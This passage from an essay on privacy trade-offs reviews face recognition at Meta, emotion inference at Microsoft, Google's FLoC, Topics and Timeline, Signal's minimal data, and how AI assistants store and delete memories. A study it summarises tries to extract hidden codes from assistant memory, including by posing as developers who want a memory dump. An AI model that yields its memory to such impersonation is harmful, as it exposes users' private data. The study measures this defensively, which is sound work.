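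The lending study gives rough numbers for a similar loss. In a second test by Blattner and colleagues, the regulator was instead concerned about loans that would go bad in a recession. In good economic times, the lender's simple model approved 88.2% of the people who would repay and 63.2% of those who would default. The complex model with a targeted audit approved 89.3% and 55.8%, respectively. With the simple model, the lender rejected 108 more of every 10,000 people who would have repaid and lent to 734 more of every 10,000 who would default, which is bad for those borrowers as well as the lender.

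These figures depend partly on the researchers' assumption that a group of recently rejected applicants would certainly repay in good times and certainly default in bad ones. The audited model also predicted repayment less accurately than the simple model in good times, with a mean squared error of 0.125 against 0.104, because the regulator was cautious about recessions. Still, a policy that its supporters describe as protection harms the people who are refused credit under a simpler model.

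Opponents of restraint can also argue that the user should choose. If the woman wants an assistant that watches for signs of illness, a company that refuses to build one has made a medical decision for her. This is a strong objection to leaving the feature out, but a weaker one to leaving it off until she asks for it. Her consent also doesn't cover her sister, whose diagnosis the assistant would be using. Nor does a user's consent cover agents that might break into other people's systems, because most of the people at risk aren't the users.

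The company could provide much of the benefit without storing the inference. An assistant that kept the woman's three remarks could work out the warning when she mentioned the appointment and tell her, without saving a note about her health. If she later deleted her sister's diagnosis, the company would have no stored guess to track down, unless the saved conversation still contained the warning. Limiting what the company stores sacrifices more of the benefit when a warning depends on years of data. A company that deletes its records every month might miss a slow rise in someone's resting heart rate, for example.

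## What companies gave up for privacy, and what they later restored

Large companies have made choices like these in real products, some long enough ago that we can see what followed. Meta deleted a billion face templates, and Microsoft withdrew software that guessed people's emotions. Google replaced one advertising system with a more readable one, and later moved location histories onto users' phones. Signal, a non-profit messaging service, has tried from the start to hold almost no data.

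All four organisations gave privacy as a reason, but companies also drop features because of lawsuits, because the features work badly for some groups of people, or because they make the company look bad. A company that stops because of a lawsuit may start again once the legal risk falls, so knowing the motive helps predict how long the restraint will last. As before, one way to separate the motives is to ask whether the objection would remain if people had perfect tools for inspection and erasure.

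### Meta's face templates

Facebook introduced face recognition in 2010, according to Popular Science. For each user who allowed it, the software turned photos of their face into a template, a set of numbers it could compare with faces in new pictures. By 2021 more than a third of the site's daily users had opted in. That November, Pesenti (2021) announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that Meta would shut the system down and delete more than a billion templates.

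Users no longer got suggested name tags, or alerts when they appeared in someone else's photo. The loss was more important for blind users, because Facebook's automatic image descriptions, which had named people in about 4% of photos, could now only say how many people were in a picture. Pesenti, then Meta's vice president of AI, acknowledged that knowing a photo showed a friend from school was valuable to a blind user.

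He attributed the decision to growing public concern about the technology and to rules that regulators had not yet settled. He didn't claim that Meta couldn't inspect or erase the templates. The company knew which users had one and could easily delete it.

Meta's restraint was mainly a response to legal and public pressure. In 2020 it had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting faceprints, and a $5 billion federal privacy fine in 2019 had partly concerned misleading statements about face recognition. Good Morning America also mentioned allegations of racial bias and renewed scrutiny from lawmakers. Perfect inspection tools would not resolve most of these objections, because a person who doesn't want strangers to identify her would still object even if she could read her faceprint.

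The deletion was also easy to undo. Meta kept the users' photos, and The New York Times reported at the time that the company was also keeping DeepFace, the software behind the system. A company with both can compute the templates again. Similarly, if the assistant in the coeliac example deleted its guess about the woman's illness but kept her three remarks and the model that made the guess, it could make the guess again.

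Pesenti had left room for narrower uses, such as unlocking an account or preventing fraud, and Meta returned to these first. In October 2024, Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* described two tests. In one, when Meta's software flagged an advertisement as a possible scam using a celebrity's picture, it compared the face in the advertisement with the celebrity's profile photos. In the other, users locked out of an account could upload a short video of their face, which Meta compared with the account's photos. Meta said it deleted the facial data after each comparison, whether or not the faces matched.

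Meta's new facial recognition tools, which help recover accounts and spot fake ads, came three months after it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over biometric data (Axios, *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads*, 2024). A lawsuit evidently doesn't have to stop a company from using a technology, and may instead push the company towards a version that is easier to defend. In the first countries, Meta enrolled public figures automatically and let them opt out. When it extended the scheme to the EU and UK in 2025, after talking to regulators, it required public figures there to opt in.

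By September 2025, the scheme covered nearly 500,000 public figures. Meta reported that face recognition more than doubled the number of celebrity scam advertisements it caught in testing, and that user reports of such scams fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. The increase in detection is better evidence for the technology, because Meta introduced several other measures against scams over the same period that may also have reduced user reports. These uses compare a face with one account or one celebrity and don't require a standing database of everyone who opted in, so they don't reverse the 2021 decision.

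Face recognition in smart glasses would come much closer to a reversal. Meta considered it for its first camera glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update (2026). Meta later revived the idea under the name NameTag. *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer, quotes an internal document from May 2025 that proposed launching the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. The document also described a plan to offer the feature first at a conference for blind people.

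In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put the code in the glasses' phone app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The app contained three AI models, one to find a face, one to crop it and one to turn it into a biometric signature, which the app would compare with a database on the wearer's phone. The code wasn't active. Researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the software and confirmed the findings.

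Meta removed nearly all of the facial recognition code from its smart glasses app the day after WIRED's article appeared. A spokesman called the feature "purely exploratory", and the company did not explain the timing (The Next Web, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). A month later, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring the idea. He said blind users' top request was to know who was in the room with them, and that they wanted to recognise people they knew, not search a central database (Hutchinson, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, 2026).

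EFF argues that Meta stopped using face recognition the first time only because of the legal and financial consequences, and that it will probably try again. The internal document supports this, since its writers planned around their critics' attention rather than any change in the technology. Bosworth's argument also deserves some weight, because blind users lost this function in 2021.

Pesenti had recommended on-device recognition in 2021. Keeping the database on the wearer's phone protects the wearer's privacy, but most of the faces belong to other people. WIRED found that the app would also have cropped and stored faces it didn't recognise. A woman who walked past somebody wearing the glasses couldn't ask anyone to delete her face, because she would have no way of knowing which phone held it. With Facebook's central database, she at least knew which company to ask.

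In September 2026, a group of parents and children sued Meta, alleging that it had extracted faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop NameTag. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that the case has no merit and that NameTag has not shipped to consumers. If the allegation is true, the photos Meta kept when it deleted its faceprints in 2021 helped it create new ones.

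Meta also released glasses without cameras that month. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) judged that the original aim was probably a lighter and cheaper product, though the glasses look like a concession to privacy. Meta still sells glasses with cameras, and in October two US senators asked the company how it had assessed their privacy risks. In their letter, quoted in Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026), the senators objected that Meta may keep images from the glasses' AI features and train models on them. Deleting those images later would be much harder than deleting templates from a database.

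### Microsoft's guesses about emotion, age and gender

Microsoft's Face service let other companies send in a photo and get back an analysis, which could include the person's apparent emotion, gender and age, and whether they had a beard or wore makeup. In June 2022 Microsoft closed these functions to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It kept others, such as finding a face in a picture or detecting blur. It also kept face recognition, but customers now had to apply and explain what they wanted it for.

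Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave the reasons in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022): scientists did not agree on how to define emotions, the link between an expression and a feeling might not hold across regions, groups of people and situations, and there were privacy concerns. Sarah Bird, who worked on responsible AI in Microsoft's cloud business, added that customers could use the guesses to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

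The scientific objection was strong. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that nobody can reliably read emotions from facial movements alone. Angry people often don't scowl, and people often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A recruiter who used the service to screen out angry candidates might have rejected some who were only concentrating.

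Bias only partly explains why Microsoft withdrew gender classification in 2022. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that the company's software misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then improved the software, and a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 1.5% for darker-skinned women. By 2022, the remaining objections were about how customers might use the classifications and whether software should assign people a gender from their looks at all.

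Customers could easily read and delete an output such as "anger: 0.8", so the problem wasn't legibility in the narrow sense. The case fits Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand that a company justify a high-risk inference before drawing it, which Microsoft concluded it couldn't do for emotions. Perfect inspection tools would have strengthened the objection by making the lack of justification more obvious.

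From the start, Microsoft made one exception, letting Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to blind people, keep using the withdrawn functions. A blind user who asks what a friend looks like is less likely than an employer to harm anyone with the answer. Meta had made no such exception and had also removed names from its image descriptions for blind users.

The company later softened part of the decision. Its updated documentation listed emotion and gender as retired, but listed age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup only as limited, and invited customers with a responsible use to ask for access. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has made part of this restraint compulsory by banning systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

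General-purpose AI models that accept images have also made this inference available, because they can describe the expression on a face if a user asks, without a feature built for it. Microsoft could remove emotion from the Face service by deleting a field from its output, but a general model has no such field. Its developer can train it to refuse, or can forbid the use in a contract, but both are weaker than not offering the function.

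### Google's opaque groups and readable topics

Google is the clearest example of a company choosing a more legible design. For decades, advertisers have tracked people with third-party cookies, small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on different sites. Google planned to remove them from its Chrome browser and wanted a replacement that still let advertisers reach people with particular interests.

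Google's first proposal was Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, which it tested in 2021 on a small share of Chrome users in ten countries, none of them in the EU. The browser placed each user in a group, or cohort, of people with similar browsing histories, and gave websites the cohort's number instead of the user's history.

To choose the cohort, Chrome took the web domains the user had visited in the past seven days and turned them into a string of ones and zeros with a method called SimHash. Each domain had a fixed random number for each position in the string. For each position, the browser added up the numbers for those domains and wrote 1 if the total was positive and 0 if it was negative. When two people visited many of the same sites, their totals included many of the same numbers, so their strings tended to match.

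For two users, the probability of a match at any one position is

P(match) = 1 − θ/π,

where θ is the angle between their browsing histories, treated as vectors. If both visited the same number of domains, cos θ is the fraction they have in common. Suppose two people each visited four domains and shared three. Then cos θ is 0.75, θ is about 41°, and their strings match at any given position with a probability of 0.77. For two people with nothing in common, the probability is 0.5.

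Google put users in the same cohort if their strings began with the same digits. It used 13 to 20 digits, adjusting the number so that every cohort had at least 2,000 people. With 13 digits, the two people who shared three domains would be in the same cohort about 3% of the time (0.77¹³), and the two strangers about 0.01% (0.5¹³). The test produced 33,872 cohorts.

Nobody assigned meanings to these cohorts. To learn what cohort 14,159 was interested in, an advertising company had to watch which pages its members visited and which products they bought. Google couldn't tell from the number either. To avoid exposing sensitive interests, it blocked 792 cohorts that visited sites on topics such as illness unusually often, but it could only check for topics it had thought of in advance.

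This left users with very little control. They could turn FLoC off, but they couldn't remove the effect of having read about coeliac disease, because that reading had affected the whole string rather than one part of it. A model's weights have the same problem on a much larger scale.

FLoC's large groups also protected anonymity less well than they appeared to. A user's cohort could change every week, and a website that saw the same user for several weeks could record the sequence of cohorts. In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on the Web* (2022), Alex Berke and Dan Calacci simulated this with browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices. After four weeks, the sequence was unique for more than 95% of them.

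In January 2022 Google dropped FLoC and proposed Topics. Under Topics, Chrome matched each site's address to interests on a public list, such as "Fitness" or "Travel". The list had about 350 entries at first and 469 later, and Google left out sensitive categories such as race and sexual orientation. Each week the browser worked out the user's top five topics. A participating company could request up to three topics, one for each of the last three weeks.

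For each week, the browser chose one of the five topics at random for each site and always gave that site the same one. If a news site received "Fitness", a shoe shop had only a one in five chance of receiving it too, which made it harder for the two sites to tell that they had the same visitor. About 5% of the time, the browser sent a topic drawn at random from the whole list, so no single topic proved anything about a user. A company could normally receive a topic only if it had already seen that browser on a site about that topic.

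Users could open Chrome's settings, read their topics and delete any they didn't like, which was the important difference for legibility. Google presented this as an advantage over cookies, which few people can interpret. It also answered critics of FLoC who had complained that nobody could tell what a cohort revealed. Perfect tools for reading and editing cohorts would have removed this objection to FLoC, but not the tracking problem.

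Topics gave up detail in its descriptions of each person. It classified whole sites by their addresses, so an article about marathon training on a general news site counted as news. FLoC could group people by combinations of habits that have no name, such as those of people about to move house, but a readable list can only contain interests that somebody has already named.

In Google's tests, both systems worked nearly as well for advertisers as cookies did. In 2021, Google estimated from simulations that FLoC would give advertisers at least 95% of the conversions per dollar that cookies did, a conversion being a purchase or other action the advertiser wants. In a 2023 experiment, it replaced cookies with Topics and other signals, such as the content of the page. Advertisers' spending on interest-based audiences fell by 2–7%, and conversions per dollar fell by 1–3%. The two results aren't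 directly comparable, because FLoC's figure came from a simulation and the Topics experiment included those other signals.

An independent experiment found a much worse result for the websites that carry ads. In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (2025), Zhengrong Gu, Garrett Johnson and Shunto Kobayashi studied more than 200 million ad impressions on over 5,000 sites. Removing cookies cut the sites' ad revenue by 29.1%. Adding Google's replacements, which included Topics and tools for other purposes, recovered only 4.2% of that loss, leaving revenue about 28% lower than with cookies. Google had measured results for advertisers using its own software, but the sites' revenue also depended on other advertising companies, many of which had done little to adopt the new tools.

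Making the profiles readable also did not satisfy privacy critics. The makers of the Safari and Firefox browsers declined to adopt Topics. When Yohan Beugin and Patrick McDaniel tested it on the real browsing histories of 1,207 people in 2024, they could recognise 46% of them across two sites after one week of topics and 60% after three. The share would be lower in a larger group, but the result shows that sites can recognise a user from her profile even when she can easily read it herself.

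In July 2024 Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies, and in October 2025 it said it would retire Topics and most of the related tools, citing low adoption. The UK's competition regulator, which had supervised the project because it might favour Google's own advertising business, released the company from its commitments the same day.

Google therefore never went back to FLoC. Advertisers kept cookies, which give them more information than either replacement and which most users can't read. Because Google left cookies in place, companies had little reason to adopt Topics, the more legible system. This doesn't show that people rejected legible profiles, and whether this kind of restraint can survive competition is a separate question.

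### Google Maps and the location warrants

Google had more lasting success when it changed where it stored data. Location History, an optional feature, recorded where a user's phone had been, often every two minutes or so. Users could look back at old trips in Timeline, part of Google Maps. Google held the records on its own servers, and American police had learned to search them.

Police obtained location data from Google with geofence warrants, which name a place and a time instead of a suspect. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police asked Google for data on every device within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour period. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 devices. Police then obtained more detailed movements for nine of these and the identities of three account holders, including Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted. To find the 19 devices, Google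 had to search the records of everybody who used its Location History feature. A federal appeals court later put the number at 592 million accounts.

Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. These warrants could make suspects of innocent people who had been near a crime, and federal appeals courts disagreed in 2024 about whether the searches were constitutional.

In December 2023, Marlo McGriff, a product director for Google Maps, announced that Timeline would store its records on users' phones. Users could still back up the data to Google's servers, encrypted so that Google couldn't read it. For new users, the default period before records were automatically deleted would drop from 18 months to three. McGriff's post, *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*, presented the changes as giving people more control and didn't mention the police.

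The change ended Google's role in geofence warrants based on Location History, because the company no longer has the database it would need to search. A Google employee told Forbes that the company had intended this. Police can still seize a suspect's phone, request records from mobile networks, or ask Google for location data that its other services collect. In most cases, though, they need to have a suspect first or use less precise data.

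Google had other reasons to move location records off its servers. In November 2022, it had agreed to pay 40 US states $391.5 million to settle claims that it misled users about location tracking. After the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion that summer, Google had promised to delete records of visits to abortion clinics, but outside tests found that it didn't always do so. Moving all the records off the servers avoids the need for software that can recognise and delete every sensitive visit.

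This case is therefore only partly about legibility. The objection was that both Google and the police could read the location records very well. The change gave users more control over deletion, since they could erase a trip from their phones without depending on a company to erase its copy. But it also deliberately reduced auditability, because a court that wants to establish who was near a crime has lost a source of evidence.

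The change made Timeline less convenient for users, who could no longer open it on a computer and had a separate record on each phone. They also had to choose new settings by a deadline, which varied by user from late 2024 to mid-2025. For people who missed it, Google tried to move about the last three months of data to a phone and deleted the rest, so some lost years of travel history.

In March 2025, a technical fault erased the Timeline data of an unknown number of Google users. Google told them they could restore it if they had turned on encrypted backups. The others lost it for good because the company had no copy. Making deletion reliable also makes accidental deletion permanent for users without backups, and many people don't keep them.

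### Signal's missing account data

Signal has gone furthest, and it has taken a lot of engineering to provide ordinary features without holding the data they usually need. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about two phone numbers. One had no Signal account. For the other, Signal could supply only the dates the user had created the account and last connected. It had no contacts, groups, profile name or record of messages to hand over. Signal gave a similar answer to a subpoena from California in 2021.

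Most messaging services hold a copy of each user's address book to show which friends already use the app. Signal wanted to offer the same feature without learning who knew whom. Scrambling the phone numbers with a one-way function, or hash, wouldn't have kept them secret, because there are only about ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tests a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds.

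In 2017, Signal introduced a solution that uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read. The user's app checks that the enclave is running the published code, then sends it the encrypted address book. The enclave looks for matches among registered users and returns them. It also has to hide the order in which it reads the server's memory, because that could reveal which phone numbers it is looking for. The first version did this by going through the whole list of registered users, which took a lot of computing power. A redesign in 2022 cut the number of servers from about 500 to six.

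For years Signal's servers had no record that a group existed, and a message to a group of ten people was sent as ten separate messages. The members' phones had to keep track of who belonged, so Signal couldn't reliably let an administrator remove somebody. In 2019 Signal published a new system, developed with cryptographers at Microsoft Research, and users received it in 2020. The server now stores an encrypted membership list. A member who wants to change it proves that she is on the list without revealing which entry is hers.

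Other features took even longer. Signal had no usernames until February 2024, almost ten years after the app first appeared, so people had to reveal their phone numbers to anyone they wanted to chat with. Users could not back up their messages to Signal's servers until September 2025. Before that, anyone who lost an iPhone generally lost their message history. The backup service encrypts everything with a key that only the user has, so a user who loses both the phone and the key still loses the messages.

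Signal also still requires a phone number to register, partly to limit spam, and this is the one identifier it kept. In *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (2023), Meredith Whittaker and Joshua Lund put the cost of verifying these numbers by text and call at $6 million a year, out of about $14 million for running the infrastructure.

Signal says it minimises the data it holds because nobody can steal or demand data it doesn't have. It wasn't responding to a fine or a bias scandal, and as a non-profit without advertising, it had no business that depended on the data. That makes it the purest example of data minimisation among the five, but a poor guide to what an advertising company would do. Even perfect erasure tools wouldn't remove its main concern, because a thief or a court could copy the data before the user deleted it.

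An outsider can audit Signal's system without seeing anyone's messages, because the code is public and the app can check what the enclave is running. But an investigator will find almost nothing about what a particular user did, however good the reason for asking. Signal's feature history is more encouraging for restraint, because Signal delayed usernames, backups and groups with administrators for years, then introduced all three without abandoning the rule that had delayed them.

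### Motives and reversals compared

Only the replacement of FLoC was mainly about whether people could read and edit what a system held. In the other four cases, somebody could already read the data or outputs, and the objections concerned consent, accuracy or exposure to police and thieves. Those four cases therefore give only limited support to the claim that companies will give up capabilities for legibility alone.

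| Case | Capability dropped | Main motive | Function lost | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021 | Recognising users in any photo | Lawsuits, reputation and unsettled rules | Tag suggestions, photo alerts, and names in descriptions for blind users | Face matching for scams and account recovery from 2024; NameTag code found and removed in 2026, with no consumer release by September |
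| Microsoft, 2022 | Inferring emotion, gender, age and similar traits | Doubtful accuracy and risk of discrimination | Ready-made face analysis for customers | Exception for Seeing AI; some traits available again on request |
| Google FLoC, 2022 | Grouping browsers by unnamed patterns | Legibility and privacy criticism | Finer targeting | Google announced the retirement of Topics in 2025 and kept cookies |
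| Google Maps, 2023–2025 | Holding readable location histories centrally | User control, police demands and legal risk | Timeline on computers; some users' old data | Records moved to phones, with optional encrypted backups |
| Signal, from its launch | Holding contacts, groups and profiles in readable form | Data minimisation | Group administrators, usernames and cloud backups, for years | All three added, using encryption and secure hardware |

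## AI assistants that remember: stored statements or inferred profiles

Companies that build AI assistants face a choice much like Google's between readable topics and unnamed cohorts. An assistant can keep a list of things the user has told it, or a model can write a profile of the user from past conversations. A profile can include inferences, so a company that keeps only the list gives up some of what its model could work out. OpenAI and Google both began with a list and later added a profile.

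### How a list and a profile work

Google's list was a very simple form of memory. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* tells users of its Gemini assistant to open a settings page, click "Add", type what they want it to remember and submit it. The software can then put the saved items in the model's context in later chats. Each item stays as the user typed it until they edit or delete it.

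OpenAI gave its model a larger role in choosing what to store. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. If a parent mentioned that her toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might save the fact and later suggest a jellyfish for the birthday card. The entry was still close to what she had said, and she could find it in her settings and delete it.

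With an inferred profile, the user only has to chat. A background process later has a model read many of her conversations and write down what seems useful about her work, hobbies or travel. The process runs again over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" can become "You went to Singapore in July 2026". When she starts a new chat, the software gives the model the parts of the profile that look relevant.

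In the coeliac example, a list might hold "Sister has coeliac disease" if the woman had asked the assistant to remember it. A profile might hold "Avoids gluten and may have coeliac disease", which she never said but the assistant inferred from several conversations. An assistant that uses a list may still make that guess while writing a reply, but it doesn't store the guess, so later replies don't build on it.

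### What four companies chose

OpenAI began testing its list in February 2024. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats as well. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI products, thought this made a huge difference to how ChatGPT works. In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around the background process, which it calls dreaming.

The reasons in OpenAI's *Dreaming* are all about usefulness. The list depended on strong cues, such as a user saying "remember", and its entries went out of date. OpenAI compared using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. OpenAI could offer the new version of the profile to free users only after cutting the computation required to about a fifth of what it had been.

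Google added its list in late 2024, according to Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers*. In August 2025 it let Gemini learn from past chats, with the setting on by default. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* says the company wanted an assistant that "truly understands you" and doesn't answer everyone in the same way. In January 2026 Google also let Gemini reason across a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, but only if the user connects them.

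In August 2025, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could look up past chats when a user asked. A month later, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* announced a generated summary of each user's work and preferences, so that people would not have to keep explaining their context. Willison noticed that the summary looked much more like OpenAI's design. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* that when Anthropic extended the summary to all paying users in October, it promised them "actual synthesis" rather than the "vague summaries" of its rivals.

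In August 2026 Anthropic split the summary into short files on separate topics. Claude writes these during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one. This is closer to a list, although the model still decides what to write. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objects that saving during the chat removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

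The French company Mistral tried to combine the two designs from the start. It had asked users what they wanted, and one replied, "I need a hammer, not a friend." *Make Memory work for you* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes how the company's assistant, Le Chat, saves information automatically, but as individual memories that users can edit or delete. When Le Chat uses a memory, it links to the source.

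The early lists hardly count as restraint. OpenAI described its list as a weak first attempt, and its first background process wasn't good enough to replace the list. The later change of design shows that neither OpenAI nor Google valued a fully inspectable memory enough to keep it as the only kind, though neither had promised to do so.

### Sensitive topics

Anthropic's treatment of sensitive topics is a better example of restraint. By default, Claude doesn't save memories about subjects such as health, religion or politics, although it could. Users can choose to allow these memories, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of remembering a gluten allergy when suggesting recipes. Even then, Claude won't save criminal history, immigration status or government ID numbers.

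Google mostly limits what Gemini says unprompted about sensitive matters, whereas Anthropic's default limits what Claude stores. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise its answers. But Google tries to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about matters such as health, according to *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless a user asked, and its current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

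A rule about topics is easier to apply to statements than to inferences. "My sister has coeliac disease" is obviously about health, but "I've stopped eating bread and pasta" could pass as a food preference, and Claude might save it. Anyone who later read that entry next to a note about a hospital appointment could make the guess about the user's health that the rule was meant to keep out.

### Deleting one remark

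Suppose the woman wants ChatGPT to forget her sister's diagnosis. According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, she should delete the saved memory and the chat where she first shared the information. She should also remove it from the memory summary, other chats, including archived ones, and any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Clicking "Don't mention this again" instead should make ChatGPT bring the subject up less often, but it doesn't delete the information.

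An auditor has to trace for herself which remembered details shaped a ChatGPT reply, and she can't see all of them. The summary page looks like the full memory but is only an overview. It leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use, including details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, which is a serious gap for an auditor. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped it.

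Anthropic's redesign made memory easier to read but deletion less automatic. Under the older design, when a user deleted a conversation, Claude removed that conversation's contribution from its summary within 24 hours. Now, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memories made from a conversation remain after the user deletes it, so she has to find and delete them separately. This may be easy with short files, but she has to know to do it.

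Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it to personalise answers. Deleting an email or photo from a connected app may take days to have an effect. If a human reviewer has already looked at a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) says that Google also trains on some of the summaries and inferences that Gemini uses in its answers. Deleting information from a trained model is much harder than deleting a chat.

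### Summaries leak less but survive deletion

How a company stores memories also affects how easily someone else can extract them. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) measured this with 500 cases from LongMemEval, a set of long chat histories with questions about the user. The researchers built a memory system that stored the user's raw messages, the key facts from each session, or one sentence per session. For each question, the system added the best-matching stored pieces to the model's context.

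Recall is the share of questions the assistant answered correctly. To measure extraction, the researchers hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in the users' messages and tried to get the assistant to repeat them. They asked for the code directly, asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and posed as developers who needed a dump of its memory. The table gives averages over settings in which the software retrieved one, three or six pieces.

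| What the system stored | Recall, Gemma 3 12B | Codes extracted, Gemma 3 12B | Recall, GPT-4o-mini | Codes extracted, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts instead of raw messages cut extraction by about 60% on both models and lowered recall by about five percentage points. A stricter test, which checked individual facts in the answers, found a smaller loss. With raw messages, retrieving more pieces helped both the user and the attacker. When Gemma got six pieces instead of one, recall rose from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to 90%. With key facts, extraction barely changed because most of the codes were no longer in memory.

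This looks like an argument for summarising, but I would not expect the woman's secrets to benefit as much as the codes did.

A summariser is meant to keep ordinary facts about the user, such as a sister's diagnosis, but it drops a random code because the code means nothing. When Chen and colleagues measured the two separately, Gemma's recall of ordinary facts was almost the same with raw messages (44%) as with key facts (43%), while its recall of exact strings fell.

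Summarising also made deletion less reliable, as Chen and colleagues found in a test of 50 cases. Deleting the message that contained a code removed the code completely when the system stored only raw messages. When the system stored key facts, the code was still recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, about the same rates as with no deletion. The code remained in the summary because deleting the original message did not change it.

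Three fixes each reduced this deletion residue to zero. The system could summarise the session again without the message, remove the code from every copy, or replace it everywhere with a redaction marker. Anthropic's older design was similar to the first fix because it updated the summary after a user deleted a chat.

The zeros are less reassuring for personal facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real deletion requests concern facts that a model can paraphrase, and their search for exact codes would miss a paraphrase. Each summary also came directly from a single session, so the test didn't cover cases where a system makes a guess from a summary and then derives an instruction from that guess.

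### Deleting from a model's working memory

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tried to make deletion checkable inside the model. When a language model reads a conversation, it turns each piece of text into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To choose its next word, it compares its current state with the keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. The keys and values are a temporary memory of the conversation, separate from the model's weights.

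Ramesh added software to Gemma 3 that records which exchange each key and value came from, so that a deletion request can find them. A gate then decides how much each stored row can contribute to later answers. Every row gets a coefficient, the coefficients have to add up to 1, and none can exceed

C = 1/(νn),

where n is the number of rows and ν is a setting, here 0.7. To delete an exchange, the software drops its rows and recalculates the coefficients for the rest, with the same cap. With ten rows, the cap is 1/7. If the user deletes two, the other eight can still add up to 1, because 8/7 is more than 1. If she deletes four, the other six can reach only 6/7, so the software has to rebuild the memory from the remaining text. In general, it can delete up to 1 − ν of the rows, or 30%, without rebuilding.

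Ramesh then made two checks. The first recalculated the gate independently and confirmed that the software had carried out the deletion correctly, with differences far below the limit set in advance. The second, harder check compared the edited memory with one built from a conversation that had never included the exchange. These memories can differ because the model had already read the deleted exchange when it computed the keys and values for everything that followed.

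One test conversation mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. The model answered $350,000 after Ramesh deleted the update, but still answered $400,000 when Ramesh left the update in place and told the model to forget it. Across 96 long conversations, the model gave the answer Ramesh wanted removed in 15 after an edit and in 54 after an instruction to forget. It also gave that answer in 13 when the exchange had never been included, because it could sometimes get the answer from the remaining text or its training.

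The edit worked far better than an instruction, but it left traces. For all 16 records tested, an attacker who could see the probabilities the model gave to possible answers could tell better than chance whether it had once stored the record. The attack's median score was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a smaller test, the edited model gave the deleted answers a lower probability than a model that had never seen them, and an attacker could infer from this that something was missing.

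The method was also slow, and it worked less well on some model sizes than others. The middle-sized of three versions of Gemma recalled six of eight test records with or without the gate, and the gate made it only slightly worse at predicting text. The gate reduced the number of records recalled from seven to three on the smallest version and from six to five on the largest. Deleting an exchange took about 25 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for removing it from the text and having the ordinary model reread the rest. Ramesh's software recalculated every gate, including those the deletion didn't affect, so a better version might be faster.

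That last comparison favours keeping memory as text. If a company has the conversation, it can cut out an exchange and run the model again, so the exchange doesn't affect the numbers that follow. But neither method deals with later messages that repeat the deleted fact.

### The order to keep deleted chats

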